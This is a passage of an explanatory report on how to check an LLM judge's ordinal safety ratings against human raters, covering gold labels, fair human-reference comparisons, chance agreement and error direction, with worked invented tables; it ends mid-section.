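# Measuring agreement between language-model judges and human raters on ordinal safety ratings

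## What a judge agreement study compares

A judge agreement study measures how closely a language model's ratings of AI outputs match people's ratings of the same outputs. The model, called a judge or autograder, rates another system's output using written grading instructions. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Before a developer relies on a judge to rate thousands of replies, someone has to check a few hundred of its ratings against human ones, which takes some care when the ratings are ordered levels of harm.

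Cost is the main reason for using a judge. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats expert graders as the best standard available, but a slow and expensive one. In several of its tests, a judge matched or beat a small pilot group of non-expert graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Human grading is especially expensive in safety evaluations because the material is long and the raters are specialists. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated safety evaluation for chatbots from the mental-health company Spring Health. Three clinicians read each of 90 simulated conversations, some of them thousands of words long. That makes 270 readings, and a new version of a chatbot would need a new set.

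The use of language-model judges has grown quickly as a result. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used one: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. But according to *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, some studies suggest that judges favour longer outputs and outputs from their own model family, so evaluators need to check a judge on the specific task they want it for.

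### Rubrics, dimensions and levels

A rubric is a written guide to what raters should look for and what each rating means. Its dimensions are the aspects that raters score separately. The VERA-MH rubric has five: whether the chatbot detects a possible suicide risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human care, keeps the conversation supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. The clinicians rate these one at a time because a chatbot can be warm and attentive without ever mentioning a crisis line.

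On each dimension, the rater picks a level. This report concerns ordinal scales, whose levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. On a scale of 0 to 3 for severity of harm, for example, level 3 is worse than level 2 and level 2 is worse than level 1, but the two steps may not be the same size. Other rubrics use yes-or-no answers or unordered categories. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based judging, handles all three types.

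Good rubrics pin the levels down with worded examples. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, rates medical chatbot replies for severity from 0 to 5. For instructions about treatment, "stop your insulin" is the model of a 5, and a suggestion to try an over-the-counter saline rinse is the model of a 1. Where one reply contains several kinds of risky language, Doshi takes the worst severity as the overall rating instead of adding them up, since two small harms do not make one large one. (The same study then averages the severities from three judges, which does treat the steps as equal. Almost everyone who works with ordinal ratings makes a compromise of this sort somewhere.)

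Before calculating agreement, researchers should check which direction each scale runs and whether all its options can be ranked. Directions can differ within the same rubric. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which rates advice from chatbots, a 7 means catastrophic potential harm on the severity dimension but the best possible result on safeguard adequacy. Some options can't be ranked at all. VERA-MH raters can choose "Not Relevant" when a conversation contains no sign of risk, and that option is neither better nor worse than the others. When Bentley and colleagues computed an ordinal version of their statistic, they therefore excluded every conversation-dimension pair for which a rater had chosen it.

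The gold label is the single human-derived rating that the judge has to match for each item and dimension. It is less authoritative than its name suggests. Usually several people rate the same item and the researchers combine their ratings into one. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts labelled each response without seeing the judge's output or one another's labels, and the majority label became the gold label. The rule for combining ratings can greatly change the measured agreement. In one study reviewed by Li and colleagues, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

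Studies also differ in what they show the human raters. Bentley and colleagues gave the clinicians and the judge the same items and instructions, so their comparison tests whether the judge applies a rubric the way clinicians do. The experts in *Beyond Binary Labels* labelled the responses without seeing the judge's detailed rubrics, and reviewed the quality of those rubrics as a separate task. That comparison is harder because the rubric itself can cause disagreement between the judge and the experts.

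An invented example puts the pieces together. A user writes that their chest has felt tight since the morning and asks how to calm down before a presentation. The chatbot replies:

> That sounds stressful. Breathing in for four counts and out for six might help. Nerves often cause tightness, and it should ease once the presentation is over.

Suppose the rubric has two dimensions, risk detection and harmful detail, each scored from 0 (no harm) to 3 (severe harm). The human raters settle on 2 for risk detection because the reply explains away a symptom that can signal a heart attack and never mentions medical help. They settle on 0 for harmful detail because the suggested breathing exercise would not injure anyone. These two scores are the gold labels. If the judge returns 1 for risk detection and 0 for harmful detail, it agrees with the raters on harmful detail but is one level lower on risk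 detection. The study records the result for each dimension separately.

### Agreement, association and self-agreement

People use "agreement" loosely for three properties. Agreement proper means the judge gives an item the same level as the gold label. Association means the judge puts the items in the same order as the gold labels, whatever levels it uses. Self-agreement means the judge gives the same level when it rates the same item twice, and it involves no human ratings.

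A hypothetical judge that always rates one level too high shows how much the first two can differ. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and the five replies have gold labels from 0 to 4, so the judge can always rate one level higher.

| Reply | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The judge's ratings put the items in the same order as the gold ratings, so the rank correlation, a measure of shared order that runs from −1 to 1, is 1. Exact accuracy, the share of items on which the judge gives the gold level, is 0%. Within-one accuracy, which also counts ratings one level off as correct, is 100%. All three figures are correct, but any one of them alone would give a badly wrong picture of this judge.

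Whether the shift matters depends on how the ratings are used. A researcher can still tell which of two chatbots is safer, because the shift raises both chatbots' ratings equally. But a developer who blocks every reply the judge rates 3 or higher would block reply C, which people rated 2. A judge that always rated one level too low would also have a perfect rank correlation, but with that judge the developer would let reply D through.

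Real judges show a milder form of the same gap between correlation and agreement. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also reached human level on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) treats correlation as agreement, describing correlations of 0.78 to 0.90 between pairs of judges as a "high level of agreement". Yet in the pair with the highest correlation, one judge scored 0.122 higher than the other on average, more than the standard deviation of their differences (0.090). A consistent difference like this does not lower a correlation coefficient.

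Self-agreement is the easiest of the three to obtain and to overrate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open-weight models score 300 replies from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the identical score all three times on 97.3% of replies, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. LLaMA was more consistent, but its scores correlated less with the average of nine human raters (0.275, compared with 0.340 for Qwen). Both models scored too high, LLaMA by 23 points on average. The human raters correlated with one another at 0.967, so noise in their scores does not explain the models' low correlations. A judge can therefore be consistent and still agree poorly with human raters, although these correlations don't indicate how well a large judge would do, because both judges were small and the replies came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

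This relates to the older distinction in measurement between reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent ratings are when different raters, or the same rater on different days, apply the same rubric to the same item. Validity is whether the ratings measure what the rubric's writers intended, which here is a reply's actual potential for harm.

Agreement among judges does not imply agreement with human raters. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 responses, so even if the judges agreed closely with each other, their ratings would be too lenient by that clinician's standard. Not all the human raters shared that standard, and they passed between 52% and 70% of the responses. High agreement with human labels can also be misleading. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) describes a hypothetical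 dataset in which 80% of the replies that people labelled safe contain an apology. High agreement on that dataset could come from a judge that recognises safety or from one that has only learned to reward apologies, and the dataset provides no way to tell which.

### The illustrative table

The calculations use one invented set of ratings, shown in the table below. The set covers 200 chatbot replies, each with one gold label and one judge rating for severity of harm, where 0 is none, 1 is minor, 2 is serious and 3 is severe.

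| | Judge 0 | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Gold total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold 0** | 104 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| **Gold 1** | 12 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| **Gold 2** | 3 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 25 |
| **Gold 3** | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| **Judge total** | 120 | 45 | 26 | 9 | 200 |

Each reply is counted in one cell, with its gold level given by the row and the judge's rating by the column. The judge and the gold label agree on the diagonal from top left to bottom right (104, 22, 13, 7). In the cells directly to the left or right of the diagonal, they differed by one level. For example, the judge rated 14 harmless replies and 7 serious ones as minor. The judge rated replies to the right of the diagonal more harshly than the people did, and those to the left more leniently.

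The top right corner of the table is empty, so the judge never called a harmless reply severe. The bottom left corner holds a single reply that people rated severe and the judge rated harmless. A safety team would most want to read that reply in full, although one reply in 200 will barely change any average.

The totals show how often each level appears in the judge's ratings and in the gold labels, but matching totals can hide disagreement about individual replies. Both sets have 120 replies at level 0, but only 104 of them are the same replies. The judge rated 16 harmless replies above level 0 and 16 harmful ones at level 0, so the errors cancelled in the total. The totals do differ at level 3, which appears nine times in the judge's ratings and fifteen times in the gold labels. Fifteen replies is also a small sample for assessing performance in the cases that matter most.

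Published tables of this kind, often called confusion matrices, vary in layout. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) puts human labels in rows and judge labels in columns, as here. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) puts an early version of its judge in the rows and the clinicians in the columns. One cell counts 143 cases in which the judge chose the best rating and a clinician chose a middling one, so a reader who swapped the axes would mistake this lenient judge for a strict one.

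Unlike those in the invented table, real disagreements do not always fall near the diagonal. In the later VERA-MH study by Bentley and colleagues, the most common mismatch was in a corner of the table, where the judge chose "High Potential for Harm" and a clinician chose "Best Practice". This combination made up about a fifth of all disagreements.

### The steps of a study

Researchers can follow the order of work in the same VERA-MH study, but with caution, because the evaluation's developer ran the study and employed the clinicians.

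1. Human ratings. The researchers decide who rates, train them on the rubric, and fix the rule that turns several ratings into one gold label. Here six clinicians took part, three per conversation, and the majority rating won.
2. Sample. They choose the items, making sure that serious cases are among them. The simulated users came from ten profiles that ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk.
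3. Statistics. They compute the judge's agreement with the gold labels, and the human raters' agreement with one another by the same measure. On Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic, the clinicians reached 0.77 among themselves and the judge (GPT-4o) reached 0.81 against their consensus.
4. Intervals. They work out how much the figures could shift with a different draw of items. The judge's 0.81 came with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.87.
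5. Repeated runs. They have the judge rate everything again, in this case five times over, to see how much its ratings move.
6. Decision. They compare the results with a standard and decide what the judge may do. Bentley and colleagues took an alpha of 0.70 as the mark of reliable agreement, and all four of the judges they tried cleared it against the consensus. Those same judges caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus had placed at "High Potential for Harm", so each of them missed at least one in seven.

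## Collecting human ratings and setting the human reference

Every figure in an agreement study depends on the human ratings, and many mistakes in collecting them come from doing the steps in the wrong order. Researchers should first choose and train the raters, then have each one rate alone, then measure how much the raters agree with one another, and only then merge the ratings into gold labels. If the raters discuss the items before rating them, their agreement will look excellent, but the researchers won't know how hard the items were to rate.

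The human reference is the raters' agreement with one another on the same items, computed with the same statistic as the judge's agreement with them. A judge that matches raters on 70% of replies is doing poorly if raters match each other on 90%, but about as well as another person would if they match each other on 71%.

### Choosing and training the raters

The raters should be people whose judgement the developer would rely on if cost were no object. For the VERA-MH validation, Bentley and colleagues used two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists, with 8 to 21 years of clinical experience. One psychologist and two of the others read each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it. They filled in a form of 30 items, each tied to one criterion in the rubric. Raters can drift, meaning that their standards change as they go, so the researchers recalculated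 agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the raters general feedback. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 after the first batch, 0.78 after two and 0.77 after all three. The raters' standards held fairly steady, though they might not have without the feedback.

The same company had got much worse results a few months earlier. For the concept paper of October 2025, Belli and colleagues asked 15 clinicians to rate early conversations after limited training, with a rubric whose levels were hard to tell apart. Two clinicians gave the same conversation the same rating only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. The judge matched individual clinicians more often, on 41% to 60% of ratings, but it chose "Best Practice" for 88% of its ratings, against the clinicians' 46%, and never chose "Actively Damaging", which the clinicians used for 7%. A judge that rated everything "Best Practice"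 without reading the conversations would have matched about 46% of the clinicians' ratings, while the clinicians matched one another on 43%.

In the later study, the clinicians' ratings matched in 1,121 of 1,350 pairs, or 83%. Training can't take all the credit, because the rubric, the form and the conversations had changed as well. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, single out the question format. Breaking the rubric into a sequence of narrow questions, most of them yes-or-no, made clinicians more consistent with one another and with the judge. (Bentley and colleagues concede that having a single employer could also have inflated the clinicians' agreement.)

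Raters should not see the judge's output before their own ratings are final. It may influence their ratings, and the study then compares the judge partly with itself. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes a case where a rater saw judge ratings at a second stage. Several people first scored critiques of arguments without seeing one another's scores. One of them, Emery Cooper, then re-checked most of her test-set scores while able to compare them with the ratings of the best language-model judges. Her average distance from the group's final scores fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She probably caught some slips, and the judges may also have pulled her towards their own ratings, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. The researchers had kept her first scores, so they could still test GPT-5 against those alone.

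### Turning several ratings into one gold label

Suppose three people rate the severity of one reply as 0, 1 and 3. The table shows the gold label that each of four rules gives for these ratings and for two other invented sets.

| Three ratings | Majority | Median | Rounded mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

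If the judge rates the first reply 1, that rating is correct under the median and the rounded mean, but two levels too low under the highest rating. Under the majority rule, it can't be scored until someone breaks the tie. Bentley and colleagues broke ties by taking the psychologist's rating, which for this reply could be any of the three ratings. They needed the tie-break only once in 450 sets of ratings, since 336 were unanimous and 113 split two to one. Raters with less training, or a scale with more levels, would produce more three-way splits.

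The majority rule ignores the order of the levels, so 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 3 give the same gold label. The median uses the order without assuming that the steps between levels are equal. With three raters, it equals the majority label whenever there is one, and it also settles three-way splits. With an even number of raters, the median can fall between two levels, so the researchers have to decide beforehand which way to round (up is the cautious choice for harm). The mean treats the steps as equal and can land on a level that nobody chose. For example, if two people rate a reply harmless (0) and one rates it severe (3), the mean is 1, which records the reply as minor.

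In safety work, the majority and the median have a drawback: both discard a single severe rating. That rating may be a mistake, or it may come from the only rater who noticed that the dose was wrong. Taking the highest rating preserves such warnings, but it also preserves every mistakenly severe rating, and the gold labels get harsher as more raters are added. The choice can change the most important row of the results. In the invented table of 200 replies, 15 have a gold label of 3. If those labels came from a majority of three raters, the 15 would exclude any reply that only one rater called severe.

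Discussion can reveal that a rater misread a reply or that a level is badly worded, but it takes time. In the project on conceptual arguments, the raters spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, and more time in writing, going over their scores. They resolved the vast majority of their large disagreements, and no two raters ended more than 0.3 apart. A team with 200 replies could discuss only those where two raters differ by two levels or more. Discussion can also let the most senior or most stubborn rater decide the score. The researchers should calculate the human reference from the ratings made before the discussion.

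### Comparing the judge with people fairly

In the VERA-MH validation, the judge agreed more closely with the consensus (0.81) than the clinicians did with one another (0.77). The two numbers measure agreement with different things, so they don't show that the judge was more reliable than the clinicians. A consensus is easier to agree with than any one rater because it cancels out some of the individual raters' errors.

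To see how large the effect is, suppose three raters and a judge each answer yes-or-no questions about harm correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

- Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- The majority of the three raters is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.
- The judge agrees with that majority with probability 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738.

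The judge is no better than any of the human raters, but it scores 74% against their consensus while they score 68% against one another. Against a single rater, the judge would also score 68%. The opposite error occurs when each rater is compared with a majority that includes their own vote. The raters then score 84%, and the judge looks worse than they do.

The same gap appears in real data. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) used a judge to rate generated images from 0 to 2 for how well they showed a described object. The study isn't about safety, but its scale is ordinal and it includes every comparison needed here. Four people rated 168 of the images, seeing only the image and the description. The scores below are quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance agreement, counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, and equals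 1 for perfect agreement.

| Comparison | QWK |
|---|---|
| Human against human, mean of all pairs | 0.531 |
| Judge against each of the four humans | 0.532, 0.547, 0.565, 0.581 |
| Judge against the consensus of the four | 0.729 |

The judge's agreement with individual people averages 0.556, so its lead over the human raters is about 0.03 instead of 0.20. A lead that small on 168 images could easily be due to chance. In their main text, Xu and colleagues compare the judge's 0.729 with a human figure of 0.350. This widens the gap further, because the 0.350 is a Fleiss kappa, which gives no credit for near misses. Their appendix reports the fairer figures. It also claims that replacing the judge with a fifth human would not make the measurement more reliable, which fits those figures better.

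Comparing the judge with each rater separately is the simplest fair method. Another is to compare each rater with the consensus of the others, and then compare the judge with the consensus of those same smaller groups. This second method works poorly with only three raters, because the remaining two will often disagree and leave no majority. Xu and colleagues came close to using it, but they compared the judge with the mean of all four raters instead of with groups of three. The judge's correlation with that mean was 0.698, while each rater's correlation with the mean of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657.

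In that comparison, the judge was still measured against the mean of four raters, while each human was measured against the mean of three. If raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, a correlation with the mean of *k* raters is proportional to √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)), where *r* is the correlation between two raters. With *r* at roughly 0.53, adding the fourth rater raises the correlation by about 3%. The judge's correlation with the mean of three raters would therefore be about 0.68, which is still slightly higher than the best human's.

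The judge's lead also disappears in the VERA-MH validation when the comparison is fair. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as an extra rater alongside the three clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. But half the pairs in that larger group are still clinician with clinician, so the judge's effect on alpha is diluted. The raw counts are clearer, with the judge differing from an individual clinician in 232 of 1,350 pairs of ratings and the clinicians differing from one another in 229 of 1,350. GPT-4o therefore disagreed with a clinician about as often as another clinician did, which is a good result for a judge but doesn't make it better than the clinicians.

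The same kind of comparison can also show that a judge does worse than a second person. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* scores both GPT-5 and a second person, Caspar Oesterheld, against Cooper's first ratings, using a loss that is lower when the ratings are closer. On 209 critiques, Oesterheld had an average loss of 0.139 and GPT-5 had 0.208, each with a margin of under 0.02. Both were scored against the same ratings, so noise in Cooper's ratings can't explain why GPT-5 was further away.

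Reporting agreement with both the majority rating and individual ratings takes little extra work. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for help that goes beyond what the user asked for, reports the judge's agreement with the human majority (29 of 45 items exactly, 42 within one level) and then repeats the statistics for individual ratings. The majority figures leave out a quarter of the benchmark's 60 validation items because those items had fewer than three usable ratings, a requirement that doesn't apply to the figures for individual ratings.

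A judge can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be biased enough to affect a study's conclusions. In a second round, Xu and colleagues had two people rate images for 40 new prompts, to compare two ways of instructing the image generator. On a three-level scale, the judge scored one way 0.38 points higher than the other, while the people put the difference at 0.03. Xu and colleagues dropped their claim that one way was better.

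### When the raters really do disagree

All of this treats disagreement as noise around a correct rating. But people often disagree about safety because they have different standards, and a consensus rating then hides the disagreement without resolving it.

The best-known data come from DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared several models with the 112 people who had each judged every conversation safe or unsafe. GPT-4, now a very old model, had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of all the raters. The median rater had a correlation of 0.51, and the average of three randomly chosen raters reached 0.72, so GPT-4 could have replaced one rater but not a panel of three. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the averages of the halves correlated at 0.95. The overall average was therefore stable enough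 that noise among the raters can't explain GPT-4's disagreements with it.

Movva and colleagues read those disagreements and found patterns. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people had called unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given an innocuous answer to a request for medical, legal, financial or personal advice, and the raters apparently thought it shouldn't have answered at all. GPT-4 was stricter than the majority on 21 conversations, and 15 of those involved biased statements, such as positive stereotypes, or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. A developer could address either pattern by adding a line to the rubric, but couldn't discover it from a correlation. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 agreed more with some race and gender groups than with others. Even 112 raters were too few to tell, and agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much within a group as across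 the whole pool.

One rater can also be undecided between two levels. In the earlier example of the user with a tight chest, a careful rater might find both 1 and 2 defensible for risk detection, but the form accepts only one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They propose asking each rater for a "response set", which contains all the levels the rater considers reasonable.

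Recording only one answer per rater loses information that no later analysis can restore. Suppose half the raters choose 1 and half choose 2. The raters may be split into two groups, each sure of its level, or they may all find both levels reasonable and pick one more or less at random. The recorded ratings are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove, within their model of how raters choose, that single answers determine the response sets (the levels each rater finds reasonable) only if the task tells raters what to do when several levels fit.

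This can change which judge a developer picks. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks. On the toxic-comment task, ordinary single-answer agreement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When measured against response sets, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's decisions about what to allow or block were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's. The datasets contained only single answers, so the researchers simulated the raters' response sets under a range of assumptions. Their results show that the error can be large but don't establish how large it usually is.

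Their first recommendation, which also takes the least effort, is to write the missing instruction into the task. For a severity scale, it could be "if two levels fit, choose the higher". Where that isn't possible, they suggest collecting response sets from people and from repeated runs of the judge, then comparing how often each level appears. Suppose that on a scale of 0 to 3, 60% of people include level 1 and 80% include level 2, while the judge includes level 1 in 90% of its runs and level 2 in 40%, and neither includes 0 or 3. The squared differences add up to 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The judge's score is the average of this sum over all items, and the best possible score is 0. In their simulations, when single answers already existed, collecting both single answers and response sets for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

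A single gold label misrepresents the raters when no level has a majority, or when a new group of raters would split the same way. If five people rate a reply 0 and five rate it 3, the median is 1.5, and rounding it in either direction gives a level that nobody chose. A gold label can also hide disagreement when a clear majority chose it. Suppose two replies have a gold label of 0, but the raters were unanimous on the first and four in ten chose 3 on the second. A judge that rates both replies 3 has the same error on each when scored against the gold labels, but it agrees with 40% of the raters on the second. For items like these, researchers should report the share of raters at each level and compare the judge with that distribution. If the raters fall into recognisable groups, such as doctors and patients, researchers should also compare the judge with each group separately.

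### Dividing the budget between replies and raters

With money for 600 ratings, a team could have three people rate 200 replies or ten people rate 60. The right split depends on what the team wants to measure. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings of two models, one slightly worse than the other, and checked which splits reliably detected the difference. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, a measure based on the majority label works best with many items and a few raters each, since extra raters seldom change the majority. A measure that uses the full distribution of ratings needs fewer items and generally more than ten raters on each. About 1,000 ratings in total were often enough when split well.

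Other studies reach different conclusions about whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) favored more items, because rating *n* documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. The results may not conflict, since the second study compared only one rating per item with two, and two ratings give little information about the spread of opinion. All these studies are about comparing AI models with one another, so their totals may not apply to a study that validates a judge.

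For most judge studies on a severity scale, 200 replies with three raters is the better starting point because it includes more severe replies. At the rate in the invented table (15 in 200), a set of 60 would contain only four or five, too few to say much about how the judge handles severe harm. A team that expects real disagreement could have ten people rate a small random subset and compare distributions on that subset.

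Whatever the split, the team should record who gave each rating. A harsh rater is harsh on every reply they read, so 100 ratings from one person are weaker evidence than 100 ratings from 100 people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this. With 5,000 ratings from DICES, the p-value for a difference in accuracy (roughly, how often chance alone would produce a difference that large) was 0.019 when they ignored who had rated what and 0.045 when they accounted for it. On a dataset of social media comments, where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, accounting for raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

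## Counting exact and within-one matches

Once every item has a gold label, the simplest comparison is to count how often the judge matches it, either exactly or to within one level. If *g* is an item's gold label, *j* is the judge's rating and *n* is the number of items:

- exact accuracy = (number of items with *j* = *g*) / *n*
- within-one accuracy = (number of items with |*j* − *g*| ≤ 1) / *n*

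In the invented table of 200 replies, the exact matches lie on the diagonal and total 146 (104 + 22 + 13 + 7), or 73.0%. Another 46 replies (14 + 12 + 6 + 7 + 2 + 5) lie directly beside the diagonal, where the judge was one level off. Adding them gives 192 matches within one level, or 96.0%. On the remaining eight replies, the judge was at least two levels off.

The exact and within-one match figures are easy to explain to people who don't know statistics, but hard to interpret alone, because a judge that never read the replies would also match many of the gold labels.

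### What a judge can score without reading

Suppose the judge gave each rating as often as it actually did (120, 45, 26 and 9 replies at levels 0 to 3) but assigned the ratings to replies at random. It would rate 60% of replies 0, and people also rated 60% of them 0, so both would give a 0 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of replies. The same multiplication for levels 1, 2 and 3 adds 4.5%, 1.63% and 0.34%, which brings chance agreement to 42.5%. Counting ratings one level apart as agreement raises it to 74.9%.

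A judge could also give every reply the same rating. The table compares the real judge with chance and with each of the four constant ratings.

| | Exact | Within-one |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 73.0% | 96.0% |
| Chance, with the same totals | 42.5% | 74.9% |
| Always 0 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Always 1 | 20.0% | 92.5% |
| Always 2 | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Always 3 | 7.5% | 20.0% |

The judge's exact accuracy is 13 percentage points (26 replies) higher than that of the best constant answer. Its within-one accuracy is only 3.5 points (seven replies) higher. Always answering 1 is off by more than one on just 15 replies, but those are the 15 severe replies, the most important ones to find in a safety evaluation.

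Real judges sometimes do worse than a constant answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested five judges on seven public human-rated datasets. Three were language models from their vendors' faster, cheaper ranges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five rated the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs, using the same wording and no examples. These pairs form nine panels, seven of them ordinal. The ordinal panels cover learners' essays, chatbot dialogues, answers to questions and assistant replies, and measure quality, not harm.

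One of those panels comes from HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistant replies with ratings on five-level scales. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, for 90 replies and four attributes, always giving each attribute's most common level matched 60.0% of the labels. The three language models matched between 39.2% and 54.6%. The researchers ran each decision model in two versions, for seven sets of results in total. Only one version of the Decider beat the constant answer, with 63.1%. That lead could easily be due to chance, and its training data included HelpSteer2 labels.

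The constant answer had a small advantage, because the researchers picked the most common levels from the same labels they scored it against. Its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is zero because it contains no information about which replies are better, while the seven sets of judge ratings averaged between 0.29 and 0.47. A judge that scores below a constant answer on exact accuracy may therefore still be able to tell good replies from bad ones, but its ratings can't support a claim that rests on exact accuracy.

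To correct for chance, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is the judge's gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain. For the invented table, kappa is (73.0 − 42.5) / (100 − 42.5) = 0.53. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI systems that use software tools, a judge model called Prometheus-2 gave the same verdict as other judges 42% to 52% of the time, but its kappa with them was between 0.01 and 0.07, so chance alone would have produced nearly as many matches.

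The handling of ties can also widen the gap between exact agreement and kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges choose the better of two answers. The judges matched human experts 79% to 85% of the time, with kappas of 0.38 to 0.51, and the researchers attributed the difference to chance agreement. But if both answers are equally popular, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% exact agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the exact figures leave out every pair that people called a tie and the kappas may include them.

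### Why the length of the scale matters

On a three-level scale, a judge that always picks the middle level has a within-one accuracy of 100%, whatever the replies contain. Constant answers and random guesses score lower on longer scales, as the table shows for gold labels that are equally common at every level. With *k* levels, random guessing gives an expected within-one accuracy of (3*k* − 2) / *k*², and the best constant answer gives 3 / *k*.

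| Levels | Within-one accuracy, random guessing | Within-one accuracy, best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.8% | 100% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 5 | 52% | 60% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% |

A within-one accuracy of 90% is much stronger evidence of agreement on a ten-level scale than on a four-level one, provided the gold labels are spread out. If nine in ten labels on the ten-level scale fall at the lowest three levels, a judge that always answers with the second-lowest level scores 90%.

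The results of Rao and Callison-Burch fit this pattern. On their four panels with three levels, every judge had a within-one accuracy of at least 85.9%. On one of these panels, a set of chatbot replies about everyday topics, within-one accuracy hardly separated the judges. It ranged only from 98.6% to 99.5%, while exact accuracy ranged from 58.8% to 69.4%. On the two panels with five levels, within-one accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 98.0%. The panels also differ in their texts and raters, so the number of levels may not explain all of the difference.

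A high within-one accuracy can still be informative on a five-level scale, as in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* In that study, GPT-5.4-mini judged how much of a hidden equation another model had recovered, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Five experts rated 135 of the same formulas without seeing the judge's scores. The judge matched their consensus on 90 formulas (66.7%), was one level off on 43 and further off on only two, which gives a within-one accuracy of 98.5%. Its QWK was 0.84, the same as the average for pairs of experts.

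A constant answer would have done badly on this sample. The researchers had spread it evenly over the judge's own levels, after merging the lowest two because the judge almost never used the lowest. If the experts' labels were spread about as evenly over those four groups, the best constant answer would be within one level on about 75% of formulas. The judge's 98.5% is well above that, whereas the 96.0% in the invented table is barely above its best constant answer. (Even sampling also means that the percentages describe this test set and not the judge's everyday work, where some levels are more common than others.)

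The 43 near misses could still matter, since each one moves a formula's score by 0.25. If all 43 were in the same direction, they would shift the average score by about 0.08. If half were too high and half too low, they would barely shift it. The two accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so readers need the study's cross-table to see which case is closer.

### The direction of the errors

The offset is the judge's mean rating minus the mean gold label. In the invented table, the judge's mean is (45 × 1 + 26 × 2 + 9 × 3) / 200 = 0.620 and the gold mean is (40 × 1 + 25 × 2 + 15 × 3) / 200 = 0.675, so the offset is −0.055. A negative offset means that the judge is too lenient if higher ratings mean more harm, or too strict if higher ratings are better.

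An offset of −0.055 looks negligible, but it is an average over errors that partly cancel. At each gold level, the judge's average error was:

| Gold level | Replies | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 40 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 25 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 15 | −0.80 |

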